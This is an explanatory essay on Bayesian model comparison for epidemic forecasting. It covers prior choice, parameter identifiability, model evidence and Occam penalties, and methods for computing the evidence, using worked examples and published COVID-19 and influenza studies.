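When the data are less informative, the results depend more on the prior. Bazarova, Jadebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models*, modelled 201 days of German intensive care numbers, which directly measure only one of their model's eight compartments. Fifteen parameters described how far people had reduced their contacts in successive periods. The team's first ranges for these parameters produced unrealistic epidemics in the prior predictive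 check, which compared simulations with the observed numbers, so they revised the ranges. This comparison finds gross errors quickly, but a forecaster who narrows a prior until it follows the data closely uses the data twice, which makes the model's evidence too high. Limits from outside the data, such as the size of the population, avoid this.

A vague prior can also lead to an implausible estimate. *Consistent and fast inference in compartmental models of epidemics* (2022) analyses the same school outbreak with a prior that allows almost any reporting rate between 0 and 1. One method of fitting gave an R₀ of about 7.3, which would mean that practically every boy caught the virus. Most cases were probably recorded, because the school was closed and staff were watching the pupils. The estimate of R₀ fell as the prior put more weight on high reporting rates.

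### Checking whether the data can determine the parameters

A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if several values would fit even perfect, noise-free data equally well. It is practically non-identifiable if perfect data would determine it but the actual data are too few or too noisy to do so. Modelers can, and ideally should, answer the structural question from the equations alone before any data arrive.

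Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, proved that swapping the incubation and recovery rates, with suitable changes to the starting numbers, leaves the curve of infectious people unchanged. They simulated data with an incubation rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1, then ran a standard fitting program from a million initial guesses, and about 80% of the runs ended at the swapped pair. By their formula, the swapped solution needs 2.1 times the whole population to be susceptible at the start, so a prior that limits this share to 100% would exclude it. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, note that the parameters of their SEIR-type models are structurally identifiable when the starting numbers are known.

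Practical identifiability depends on the data. The most direct of the three common checks is to simulate data from known parameter values, fit the model to them and see whether the fit recovers the values. Fitting one simulated data set catches coding errors but may recover the values by chance, so *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) uses repeated simulation.

To compute a profile likelihood, the modeller takes one parameter at a time, fixes it at each value on a grid, fits all the others, and records the best likelihood. A sharp peak means the data determine the parameter. A flat profile means the other parameters can compensate for almost any value. By the usual 95% rule, the modeller rejects a value if its log likelihood is more than 1.92 below the best.

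The third check uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the expected data change when the parameters change slightly. For counts with Poisson noise and expected values μₜ, its entries are

$$F_{ij} = \sum_t \frac{1}{\mu_t}\,\frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Early in an SIR epidemic with a known starting number I₀, μₜ is about I₀e^{(β−γ)t}, and the matrix for β and γ becomes

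$$F = \Big(\sum_t t^2 \mu_t\Big)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the boarding school's day-four problem in matrix form. Raising β and γ by the same amount does not change the predictions, so the data contain no information about that direction. In larger models, a computer can find weakly constrained directions by calculating the eigenvectors of F with eigenvalues near zero. The calculation is quick even with many parameters, but its result applies only near the parameter values where F is calculated.

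Zhang and colleagues used this method on their New York model. Five parameters were structurally identifiable from the three data series, but three were strongly correlated: the transmission rate, the share of infected people who develop symptoms, and the infectiousness of people without symptoms relative to those with them. When the team fitted all five in each of seven periods, the estimate of relative infectiousness jumped between 0 and 1 from one period to the next, which makes no biological sense.

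Hossain and Alam checked identifiability before they compared forecasts. They simulated epidemics in a population of one million, with a true order of 0.9 and a peak on day 95. With 60 days of data, the profile likelihood rejected wrong orders in at most 5% of the simulations, and the order's standard error, calculated from the Fisher information, was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation, fits with orders of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 matched the first 60 days about equally well but predicted peaks of 38,147, 25,517 and 21,806 cases a day. The true peak was 29,070.

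The forecasts failed, as these checks would suggest. The nominal 90% intervals of the plug-in forecasts contained the actual peak in 2% of simulations. Averaging over the possible orders raised this to 55% with 60 days of data and 95% with 80 days. These simulated counts had only Poisson noise. With noisier counts, the averaged forecasts' intervals contained the peak in about 70% of cases at best.

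The same checks can guide the choice of fitting method. In *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models*, Mohammed, Karami and Chowell (2026) examined structural identifiability and then scored fits and forecasts from three models. Bayesian fitting did better than frequentist fitting when observations were limited or indirect, as in a COVID-19 model with unreported cases.

### What to do with a parameter that fails

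The simplest remedy is to fix the parameter at a published value. Zhang and colleagues fixed the share of infections that cause symptoms at 0.6 and the relative infectiousness of those that do not at 0.75, and could then estimate the other parameters. But a fixed value hides uncertainty, so the forecaster should repeat the forecast with other plausible values. Hossain and Alam fitted the first 40 days of the American COVID-19 epidemic with infectious periods of 5, 7 and 10 days. The fits were almost equally good, and the growth rate stayed close to 0.12 per day. In an ordinary SIR model, that growth rate gives an R₀ of 1.6, 1.8 or 2.2 for the three periods respectively. Any of the three periods would therefore be safe to use in a forecast for next week, but not in a forecast of the epidemic's final size. A prior based on medical studies also accounts for this uncertainty, and it allows the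 forecaster to average over the plausible values in a single forecast.

When the data determine only a combination of parameters, the forecaster can estimate that combination instead of each parameter. Bazarova and colleagues fixed the baseline contact rate and the transmission probability at 1, because only their product mattered, and let the contact reductions account for all the variation. Similarly, the forecaster can merge two compartments that no data series distinguishes. Neither step is suitable if the forecast depends on the distinction it removes, as a forecast of hospital beds does when the only data are cases and deaths.

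In that case the forecaster needs other data, and the identifiability checks can show in advance which data would help. In Zhang and colleagues' model, adding hospital admissions to cases and deaths makes both hospital shares identifiable. In Switzerland, the antibody survey did more to determine the reporting rate than months of case counts. If no such data exist, an honest forecast shows results for the parameter's whole plausible range.

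## Model evidence and what it charges for extra parameters

In the five-week example, the forecaster still has to choose between the straight line and the curve, whose extra parameter c sets the bend. The line is the curve with c set to zero, so the best-fitting curve always fits at least as well as the best-fitting line, even when c is fitting only noise. Comparing their best fits therefore can't show which model to choose. Model evidence scores each model on every parameter value its prior allows, not only the best one.

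### Averaging the likelihood over the prior

For a model M with parameters θ, the evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

$$P(Y \mid M) = \int P(Y \mid \theta, M)\,P(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta.$$

The model evidence is the denominator of Bayes' rule. Modellers could estimate it by averaging the likelihood of the observed data over parameter values drawn from the prior, but this is too slow for most epidemic models, so they use other methods.

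Suppose a model's prior gives equal weight to ten possible infection rates. The observed counts have a probability of 0.02 at one of these rates and practically zero at the other nine, so the model's evidence is 0.002. A second model that fixed the rate at that one value before the data arrived has evidence of 0.02. Both models have the same best fit, but the second gave the data ten times the probability because it put no prior weight on the nine rates that turned out to be wrong.

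The ratio of the two numbers is the Bayes factor, here 10 in favour of the rival. The forecaster multiplies the odds between the two models before seeing the data by this factor to get the odds afterwards. If the models seemed equally likely at the start, the final odds equal the Bayes factor.

### Why flexible models tend to score lower

The standard explanation of how evidence guards against overfitting comes from the physicist David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). A model's evidence is a probability distribution over all the data sets that could have occurred, so it has to add up to one. A simple model puts its probability on a narrow range of data sets, while a flexible model spreads its probability over many more, so each gets less. If the data fall within the simple model's range, the simple model has the higher evidence, and no separate penalty for complexity is needed. *It's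 all in your head* (2026) traces the history of this "automatic Occam's razor" and regards its existence as well established.

For the five weekly death counts, the line and the curve make the same predictions about the level of deaths, the growth rate and the leftover scatter, so only the bend estimated from the counts can distinguish them. If the line is right, this estimate differs from zero only because of noise, and its standard deviation is 0.053. If the curve is right, the true bend varies as well, and with the prior standard deviation of 0.5 used earlier, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.503.

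Under the straight-line model, the estimated bend has a 95% probability of falling between −0.10 and 0.10. Under the curved model, the 95% range is −0.99 to 0.99. The actual estimate was −0.079, where the line's probability density is 2.50 and the curve's is 0.78. The Bayes factor for the curve is 0.78/2.50, or 0.31, so the evidence favours the straight line by about 3 to 1.

The curve scores badly because most of the epidemics its prior allowed for look nothing like this one. If c were 0.5, one standard deviation from zero, deaths in weeks 1 and 5 would be 7.4 times as high relative to week 3 as steady growth implies. At the fitted value they are 27% lower. The two densities are equal at an estimated bend of about 0.114 in either direction. A stronger bend would favour the curve, by about 9 to 1 at −0.16, twice the observed value.

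MacKay also described a case in which evidence alone misleads, the hypothesis that the data would be exactly what occurred. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had called this the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. Its evidence is enormous, but its prior probability is tiny because it is one of an immense number of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set. A forecaster who looks at the counts and then sets the prior for c to a narrow spike at −0.079 is doing something similar on a smaller scale.

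### The Occam factor for one parameter

The evidence can also be split into a term for fit and a term for flexibility. As *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) defines it, the Occam factor W is the evidence divided by the maximum likelihood:

$$P(Y \mid M) = L_{\max} \times W.$$

W can't exceed 1, because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it.

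For one parameter with a normal prior and a normal likelihood, the calculation takes only a few lines. Let the prior for c have mean zero and standard deviation Σ, and let the data give a best estimate ĉ with standard error σ. The likelihood is then $L_{\max}$ multiplied by exp(−(c − ĉ)²/2σ²), and

$$W = \int \frac{1}{\Sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-c^2/2\Sigma^2}\; e^{-(c-\hat c)^2/2\sigma^2}\,dc.$$

Completing the square in the exponent turns the integrand into a constant times a normal curve in c. The width s of that curve is the posterior standard deviation, given by 1/s² = 1/σ² + 1/Σ². Integrating gives

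$$W = \frac{s}{\Sigma}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\hat c^2}{2(\Sigma^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

The first factor is the posterior width divided by the prior width. MacKay suggested thinking of a model as a collection of equally plausible submodels, only one of which remains plausible given the data. In that picture, the first factor is one divided by the number of submodels. The second factor is smaller when the estimate lies far in the tail of the prior.

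In the five-week example σ is 0.0535 and Σ is 0.5, so s is 0.0531 and the first factor is 0.106. The data have in effect eliminated all but one of about nine submodels. The second factor is 0.988, because −0.079 is well within the prior's spread. The two factors lower the natural log of the evidence by 2.24 and 0.01, or 2.25 in total.

The improvement in fit offsets part of this penalty. The estimate of c is 1.48 standard errors from zero, so the curve's maximum log-likelihood is higher than the line's by 1.48²/2, or 1.09. The log Bayes factor for the curve is 1.09 − 2.25 = −1.16, which gives the same Bayes factor of 0.31 as before. The two models would have tied if the estimate of c had been about 2.1 standard errors from zero, which would have raised the maximum log-likelihood by 2.25. The gain of 1.09 also overstates the real improvement, because, as MacKay noted, each parameter the data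 determine well will fit some of the noise. For a parameter with no real effect, this raises the maximum log-likelihood by half a unit on average.

The parameters a and b do not affect this comparison because their Occam factors cancel: both models give them the same priors, and the estimate of c is independent of theirs. This cancellation is the only reason the example could use flat priors for a and b. A flat prior for c, which only one model contains, would make Σ infinite and W zero, so the comparison would favor the line whatever the data.

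### Average fit minus information gained

A second way of splitting the evidence works for any model, with any number of parameters and without normal distributions. Rearranging Bayes' rule and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln P(Y) = \ln P(Y \mid \theta) - \ln \frac{P(\theta \mid Y)}{P(\theta)}.$$

This holds at every parameter value θ that the posterior allows, and the left side is the same at all of them. The average of the right side over the posterior must therefore also equal ln P(Y):

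$$\ln P(Y) = \big\langle \ln P(Y \mid \theta) \big\rangle_{\text{posterior}} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first term on the right is the average log-likelihood over the posterior, which measures how well the model fits across the parameter values that remain plausible. The second term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how much the data have changed the forecaster's beliefs about the parameters. It is the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability at each parameter value, averaged over the posterior. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *unimpeded* (2025), which describes a public library of cosmological model fits, explains it as roughly the logarithm of the prior volume divided by the posterior volume. If the data halve the range of a uniformly distributed parameter, for instance,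 the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. For independent parameters, the divergences add up.

*Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio $r$ and neutrino masses $m_\nu$* (Hergt, Handley and colleagues, 2021) describes the formula as parameter fit minus Occam penalty. Others call the two terms accuracy and complexity. Li and colleagues used the formula to interpret their COVID-19 results because it shows whether one model beats another by fitting better or by needing less fine-tuning.

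For a normal prior and posterior, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{\Sigma}{s} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s^2 + \bar c^{\,2}}{2\Sigma^2},$$

where $\bar c$ is the posterior mean of c, −0.078 in the five-week example. The three terms are 2.24, −0.50 and 0.02, which add up to 1.76. The table compares the curve with the straight line in natural logarithms.

| Step | Curve minus line |
|---|---|
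| Maximum log-likelihood | +1.09 |
| Averaging the fit over the posterior instead of taking the best | −0.49 |
| Posterior mean log-likelihood | +0.60 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence for c | −1.76 |
| Log evidence | −1.16 |

Of the 2.25 penalty, 1.76 is the information about c gained from the data. The other 0.49 arises because the forecaster does not know c exactly, and values around the best estimate fit slightly less well. The Occam factor is easier to calculate by hand, but the divergence is more useful for identifying which parameters add to the penalty.

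### Do unconstrained parameters lower the evidence?

Many modellers believe that evidence automatically rejects parameters that the data cannot determine. Adhikari and colleagues make this claim in the appendix to the PyRoss report, in their discussion of Simulana. They write that Occam factors "penalize models with parameters that are unconstrained by the data available", and that among models that fit equally well, the more parsimonious one always has more evidence.

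The identity contradicts this. If the data contain no information about a parameter, its posterior is the same as its prior, so the divergence between them is zero. The likelihood is the same at every value of the parameter, so the average fit does not change. Adding the parameter therefore leaves the evidence unchanged. *Multi-system Bayesian constraints on the transport coefficients of QCD matter* (2020), a nuclear physics paper, reaches the same result from the definition of the evidence. Doubling the prior range of such a parameter doubles both the integral over the likelihood and the prior volume that divides it, so the evidence stays the same.

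Suppose the ministry in the five-week example orders restrictions at the end of week 5. Nobody knows how well they will work, so the forecaster adds a parameter d for how much they reduce the weekly growth rate from week 6 onwards. The prior for d is uniform from 0, meaning no effect, to 0.8, at which deaths would fall about as fast as they had been rising. No value of d changes the probability of the first five counts, so the straight line has the same evidence with d as without it, even though the extra parameter doesn't improve the fit.

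Hergt and colleagues call this fact "widely unappreciated", and even some specialists have argued the opposite in print. *Analytic Methods for Cosmological Likelihoods* (2010) argues that evidence counts against models with arbitrary unconstrained parameters, and even gives a model with an entirely unconstrained parameter a probability of zero. It suggests, among other things, setting the prior range from the Fisher matrix, at around ten times the width that the data allow. The prior then widens as the data get weaker, so the penalty for every parameter is about ln 10, or 2.3 units, however little the data reveal about it. If the forecaster fixes the prior beforehand, the posterior cannot spread beyond it, and the penalty falls to zero as the data get weaker.

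The belief probably also comes from simpler scores that count parameters. The Akaike information criterion, for example, adds 2 for each parameter to minus twice the maximum log-likelihood, and the model with the lower total is preferred. The Bayesian information criterion instead adds the logarithm of the number of data points for each parameter. *Bayes in the sky* (2008) explains that both criteria penalize a parameter whether or not the data constrain it. With five counts, d would add 2 to the first score and 1.6 to the second, even though the counts do not depend on d.

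A parameter lowers the evidence when the data confine it to a small part of its prior range without improving the fit much. Hergt and colleagues give an example from cosmology, where the parameter r measures the strength of gravitational waves from the early universe. The standard cosmological model sets r to zero, and the satellite data they used show only that it is below roughly 0.06. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the data leave about 6% of the range, which suggests odds of about 17 to 1 against including r. Their full calculation gave about 20 to 1.

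They then made the prior uniform in the logarithm of r, from 0.00001 to 1. The data excluded only about the top quarter of this logarithmic range, a penalty of less than 0.3 units, and the two models came out essentially equally likely. Extending the range down to 0.0000000001 made hardly any difference, because the added values are all too small for the satellite to distinguish from zero.

### Parameters that matter only in combination

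Compartment models often contain parameters that the data constrain only jointly. On the fourth day of the boarding school outbreak, the counts determined the growth rate β − γ but neither β nor γ by itself. Suppose one model fixes γ and gives β a prior standard deviation of 1, and another also gives γ a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior standard deviation of the growth rate is 1 in the first model and 1.12 in the second. The early counts narrow the growth rate to the same range in both models, so the second model's extra penalty is about ln 1.12, or 0.11 units. The penalty is small because it reflects only the slightly wider prior range of growth rates, even though the second model allows values of γ that imply very different peaks.

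Adhikari and colleagues may therefore still be right that CovidSim would not have had more evidence than their simple model in Simulana, but for a different reason. Parameters with no influence on the national totals would not lower CovidSim's evidence. Others, such as infection rates in homes and workplaces, do affect the totals, and wide priors on them would have allowed for many different national epidemics, most unlike the one that occurred. How much this would lower the evidence depends on the priors.

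### Equal evidence, different forecasts

*Bayes in the sky* recommends a second number for cases in which two models have nearly equal evidence. It is the effective number of parameters that the data have measured, and for one normally distributed parameter it equals

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2/\Sigma^2}.$$

In the five-week example, this number is 0.99 for c and zero for d, so the data measured c about as fully as they can measure any one parameter. For models of any shape, Hergt and colleagues estimate a similar number as twice the variance of the log-likelihood over the posterior, which the forecaster can compute from existing posterior samples alone.

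If the larger model has the same evidence as the smaller one but a higher effective number of parameters, the data were good enough to measure the extra parameter, and the better fit only just offset the penalty for adding it. *Bayes in the sky* advises choosing the simpler model in that case. If both the evidence and the effective number are the same, the data cannot yet show whether the parameter is necessary. This distinction matters to forecasters because a parameter that had no effect on the past may have a large effect on the future.

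Three versions of the straight-line model show this. One ignores the restrictions, one assumes they reduce the weekly growth rate by exactly 0.4, and one averages over the prior for d. All three have the same evidence. The curve is included for comparison.

| Model | Bayes factor against the plain line | 95% interval for week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Line, no effect of restrictions | 1 | 250 to 1,400 |
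| Line, d fixed at 0.4 | 1 | 50 to 290 |
| Line, d uniform from 0 to 0.8 | 1 | 20 to 760 |
| Curve, c averaged over its posterior | 0.31 | 1 to 1,600 |

This example limits a claim that Friston, Parr and colleagues made in *Dynamic causal modelling of COVID-19* (2020), which applied methods from brain imaging to a compartment model of the pandemic. They wrote that a forecaster who picks the model with the most evidence will predict later data well and avoid both overfitting and overconfidence. Choosing by evidence does guard against the overconfidence that comes from tuning a parameter closely to the data for a small gain in fit. But the first three models in the table tie for the highest evidence, and the intervals of the first two barely overlap, so at least one of those two must be overconfident, and the first five counts cannot show which.

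A forecaster who uses evidence to prune a model should therefore expect such parameters to stay in, or their removal to make little difference to the evidence. Li and colleagues found this with a parameter for the easing of lockdown in England and Wales, which stayed close to its prior and barely affected the evidence but widened the forecast considerably. The forecaster has to decide whether to keep a parameter like this by considering what the forecast depends on. If the ministry has ordered restrictions, d belongs in the model, and the forecaster should draw a new value for it from the prior in each simulated future. Fixing d at 0.4 narrows the interval from 20–760 to 50–290 without lowering the evidence, but nothing in the five weeks of counts justifies the narrower interval.

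## Computing the evidence

The evidence in the five-week example can be calculated exactly because the noise and the prior for c are both normal and c enters the equation linearly. This is rarely possible for epidemic models. Even in the SIR model, the likelihood is too complicated a function of β and γ to integrate by hand, so forecasters estimate the evidence numerically. The error in the estimate can be larger than the difference in evidence between the models.

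Averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior works for one parameter. About one in six draws of c lands within two standard errors of the best estimate, so a few thousand draws give a good average. With ten independent parameters that the data determine equally well, only about one draw in 50 million comes that close on all ten, so the average depends on draws that the program will probably never make.

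Forecasters can estimate parameters without computing the evidence by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, the program takes the ratio of the likelihood times the prior at two parameter values, and the evidence cancels out. Because it cancels, MCMC's output does not include the evidence.

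### Replacing the posterior with a simpler shape

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution, which has a known integral. The forecaster finds the posterior's peak $\hat\theta$ with an optimisation program and measures how sharply the logarithm of likelihood times prior curves there. Inverting the matrix of second derivatives and changing its sign gives a covariance matrix C. For a model with p parameters,

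$$P(Y) \approx (2\pi)^{p/2}\,|C|^{1/2}\,P(Y \mid \hat\theta)\,P(\hat\theta).$$

This takes one optimisation, and the result is exact in the five-week example. *Bayes factors for accelerated life testing models* (2021) cites the standard advice that the formula works well for symmetric likelihoods and a moderate number of parameters. *Computing the Bayesian Factor from a Markov chain Monte Carlo Simulation* (2009) calls the formula the most widely used approximation but often "far from adequate".

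The Laplace approximation fails when the posterior is not shaped like a normal curve. If a parameter cannot be negative and its likelihood peaks at zero, half of the fitted curve covers impossible values, and the formula gives about twice the true evidence. The five counts do not constrain the restriction parameter d at all, so its posterior has no peak and the formula gives no finite answer. If the result changes when the forecaster repeats the calculation with the logarithm of a rate instead of the rate, the approximation may be poor, because the true evidence would stay the same.

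Variational methods also use a simpler distribution, q, but adjust it until it matches the posterior as closely as its shape allows. The program maximises the *free energy*

$$F = \big\langle \ln P(Y \mid \theta) \big\rangle_q - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}),$$

which is average fit minus information gained, with q in place of the posterior. The log evidence equals F plus the divergence of q from the true posterior. F is therefore never too high, and it is exact if q matches the posterior. Friston and colleagues used this method for their COVID-19 models because it is fast enough to score many models.

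The gap is unknown and can differ between models. If two parameters have a posterior correlation of 0.99, as β and γ might early in an outbreak, and q treats them as independent, F is too low by −½ ln(1 − 0.99²), or 1.96. A rival model that fixes γ has no such gap, so the estimated Bayes factor is biased in its favor by a factor of about seven. Strong correlations or several peaks in an MCMC sample are a sign of this problem. Programs that calculate F with a Laplace approximation can also overestimate the evidence.

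### Thermodynamic integration

Thermodynamic integration, also called the power posterior method, moves from the prior to the posterior in steps. The forecaster raises the likelihood L to a power t between 0 and 1, so that at t = 0 the distribution is the prior and at t = 1 it is the posterior. Let z(t) be the integral of $L^t$ times the prior, so that z(0) is 1 and z(1) is the evidence. The slope of ln z(t) equals the average of ln L over the distribution at t, which gives

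$$\ln P(Y) = \int_0^1 \big\langle \ln L \big\rangle_t \, dt.$$

The program runs MCMC once at each of a series of values of t, called temperatures, records the average log-likelihood from each run, and computes the area under the curve of these averages against t.

The spacing of the temperatures matters because the curve is usually steepest near the prior. In the five-week example, the average log-likelihood at t = 0 is 44.8 below its maximum, and at t = 1 it is 0.5 below. Almost half of that rise occurs before t reaches 0.01. The trapezium rule with ten equal steps gives an estimated Occam penalty of 3.60 instead of 2.25, which makes the odds for the straight line 12 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The usual spacing, $t_j = (j/10)^5$, puts most temperatures close to zero and gives a penalty of 2.40.

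The error can reverse a conclusion. Alharthi, Kypraios and O'Neill (2018), in *Bayes factors for partially observed stochastic epidemic models*, simulated an outbreak in which 87 of 100 people caught the disease and new infections rose less than proportionally with the number of infectious people. They compared the model that had generated the data with an ordinary SIR model. The table gives the log Bayes factor in favour of the SIR model, so it should be negative.

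| Temperature steps | Priors with mean 1 | Priors with mean 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.1 | +4.6 |
| 20 | −8.0 | −9.7 |
| 40 | −8.3 | −10.6 |
| 100 | −7.9 | −10.2 |

With wide priors and ten steps, the estimate favours the wrong model by about 100 to 1. The forecaster can detect this error by doubling the number of steps and checking whether the estimate changes, or by plotting the average log-likelihood against t and looking for large jumps between neighbouring points.

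Two refinements reduce the error. Steppingstone sampling uses the same MCMC runs but avoids the trapezium rule by estimating the ratio z(t₂)/z(t₁) for each pair of neighbouring temperatures and multiplying the ratios together. Li and colleagues shortened the path for their model of England and Wales by starting from a normal distribution fitted at the posterior's peak instead of from the prior.

### Nested sampling

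Nested sampling replaces the integral over all the parameters with an integral over one quantity, the share of the prior in which the likelihood exceeds a given level. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Draw several hundred "live points" from the prior.
2. Remove the point with the lowest likelihood and record that likelihood.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior that has a higher likelihood.
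4. Repeat until the remaining points could add almost nothing to the total.

With n live points, each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by a fraction of about 1/n. The evidence is the sum of the recorded likelihoods, each multiplied by the share removed at that step. The standard error of the log evidence is roughly $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/n}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from prior to posterior. With 100 live points, the error is 0.13 for c, which has a divergence of 1.76, and 0.63 for a model with a divergence of 40. The second model needs about 4,000 replacements to reach the posterior.

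Step 3 is the difficult part because the region with a higher likelihood becomes tiny and may split into separate pieces. *Computing the Bayesian Factor* notes that the program must still explore the posterior thoroughly, the problem MCMC was designed to solve. If the program misses a narrow peak, the evidence comes out too low, and the reported error does not account for the missed peak. Runs that differ by more than that error are the warning sign. Li and colleagues chose thermodynamic integration over nested sampling because they could check its convergence and numerical error more reliably.

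### Importance sampling and the harmonic mean

Drawing from the prior wastes most of the draws, so importance sampling draws from a distribution q that lies close to the posterior and corrects for the difference:

$$P(Y) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(Y \mid \theta_i)\,P(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}, \qquad \theta_i \text{ drawn from } q.$$

Touloupou, Alzahrani and colleagues (2015), in *Model comparison with missing data using MCMC and importance sampling*, recommend sampling the posterior by MCMC, fitting a normal distribution to the sample, and then drawing from a mixture of 95% that distribution and 5% the prior. Including the prior ensures that no term in the sum exceeds 20 times the maximum likelihood. Otherwise, a draw far from the peak could have a tiny q and dominate the sum.

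One test of the method used simulated data about the spread of pneumococcal bacteria in 66 families. The model had 11 parameters, and 6,500 carriage states between swabs were unobserved, so the program also had to estimate the likelihood for each draw. Every method had about the same computing time, and each estimate was repeated 50 times to measure how much the log evidence varied.

| Method | Standard error of log evidence |
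|---|---|
| Importance sampling with the 95/5 mixture | 0.018 |
| Chib's method | 0.486 |
| Power posteriors | 1.936 |
| Harmonic mean | 5.331 |

Chib's method rearranges Bayes' rule at a single parameter value and uses extra MCMC runs to estimate the posterior density there. The comparison somewhat favoured importance sampling, because the posterior was close to normal and the power posterior method had to divide its computing time among about 20 temperatures. With more parameters, a good proposal distribution q for importance sampling is harder to find. When a handful of draws supply most of the importance sampling sum, q matches the posterior poorly and the estimate is unreliable.

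The harmonic mean estimator is tempting because it needs nothing but the posterior sample that the forecaster already has:

$$P(Y) \approx \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(Y \mid \theta_i)}\right]^{-1}, \qquad \theta_i \text{ drawn from the posterior}.$$

The harmonic mean estimator uses the fact that the average of 1/L over the posterior is exactly 1/P(Y), so the evidence is the reciprocal of that average. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) omits this outer reciprocal from its formula, which therefore estimates 1/P(Y) instead of P(Y).

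The harmonic mean estimator fails because 1/L is largest where the model fits worst, and a posterior sample contains almost no draws from there. Ten thousand posterior draws of c usually run from about −0.28 to 0.13, a range that holds only about a third of the prior's probability. The estimate is therefore typically about three times too high, which turns the 3 to 1 odds for the straight line into a tie. Occasionally a draw from further out makes the estimate fall sharply. The variance of 1/L is infinite in this example, so the estimate improves very slowly as the sample grows. In Touloupou and colleagues' tests, the harmonic mean sometimes favoured the wrong model. *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) reports accurate results from a modified version that uses machine learning to choose a target distribution that avoids the large variance.

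### Neural evidence estimation

All these methods need a likelihood, or at least an estimate of one. Many stochastic epidemic models make it easy to simulate an outbreak but very hard to calculate the probability of the observed one, because the calculation must cover every possible history of unrecorded infections. Chatha and colleagues' method, neural evidence estimation, needs only the simulator.

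The forecaster simulates data sets from the prior, as in a prior predictive check, and discards the parameter values. Chatha and colleagues used 2,000 data sets for each model. Each data set is a random draw from P(Y). The forecaster then trains a normalizing flow, a type of neural network, to learn this distribution by maximising the average log density of the simulated data sets. The flow turns complicated data into draws from a normal distribution. Because its steps are invertible, the program can calculate the probability density of any data set. The density at the observed data is the estimate of the evidence.

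To check the network, Chatha and colleagues mixed simulated data sets with ones generated by the flow and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Accuracy near 50% on new examples means the two are hard to distinguish. Training the network usually took less than two minutes per model on a laptop, and the trained network scores any further data set almost instantly. Chatha and colleagues tested the method on simulated epidemics before applying it to a real influenza outbreak.

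The method has trouble with long data series. For the influenza outbreak, the team reduced 59 daily counts to 20 three-day averages, and the classifier still reached up to 60% accuracy. Averaging can remove details that distinguish the models. It also changes the data, so scores are comparable only between models that use the same averages. Flows work with continuous quantities, so the team added a little noise to the counts, which may bias the evidence.

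The method has a more serious problem with models that fit badly. Training penalises a network heavily for giving almost no probability to a data set that occurred in the simulations, so the network tends to spread its probability too widely. As Chatha and colleagues acknowledge, this can overestimate the evidence for data that a model rarely produces, which makes a poor model look better than it is. The method also has no guaranteed bound on its error. The classifier checks the distribution as a whole, so a flow can pass the check and still be wrong at the observed data. If none of the 2,000 simulated outbreaks looks much like the real one, the network is extrapolating, and the forecaster should be suspicious of its estimate.

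### AIC, BIC and DIC

Many modellers avoid the integral and use the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC), which they can calculate from a fitted model. With k parameters, n data points and maximum likelihood $L_{\max}$, the formulas are

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L_{\max}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L_{\max}.$$

Chatha and colleagues' printed formula for AIC leaves out the 2 before the logarithm, which would halve the credit for a better fit. The deviance information criterion (DIC) uses the posterior sample instead of the best fit:

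$$\mathrm{DIC} = -2\langle \ln L \rangle + p_D, \qquad p_D = 2\big[\ln L(\bar\theta) - \langle \ln L \rangle\big],$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the posterior, $\bar\theta$ is the posterior mean and $p_D$ is an effective number of parameters. Lower is better for all three.

AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict a new data set from the same process, measured as minus twice the log-likelihood. DIC estimates the same quantity but counts a parameter only to the extent that the data determine it. Of the three, only BIC approximates the evidence (as minus twice its logarithm), and the approximation holds only when there are many data points.

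In the five-week example, adding c lowers −2 ln $L_{\max}$ by 2.19. The table compares this gain with each criterion's penalty, and its last row gives the exact evidence on the same scale.

| Criterion | Penalty for c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.00 | curve by 0.2 |
| BIC | 1.61 | curve by 0.6 |
| DIC | 1.98 | curve by 0.2 |
| −2 × log evidence, prior width 0.5 | 4.51 | line by 2.3 |

AIC and DIC favour the curve because they hardly depend on the prior. They measure how well the curve predicts after c has been estimated from the data, so they ignore the strongly curved epidemics that the prior allows, which lower the curve's evidence. Neither result is a mistake, but the small preference for the curve is not a reason to trust a forecast for week 9. AIC estimates how well a model predicts new data from the same five weeks, where an error in c barely matters.

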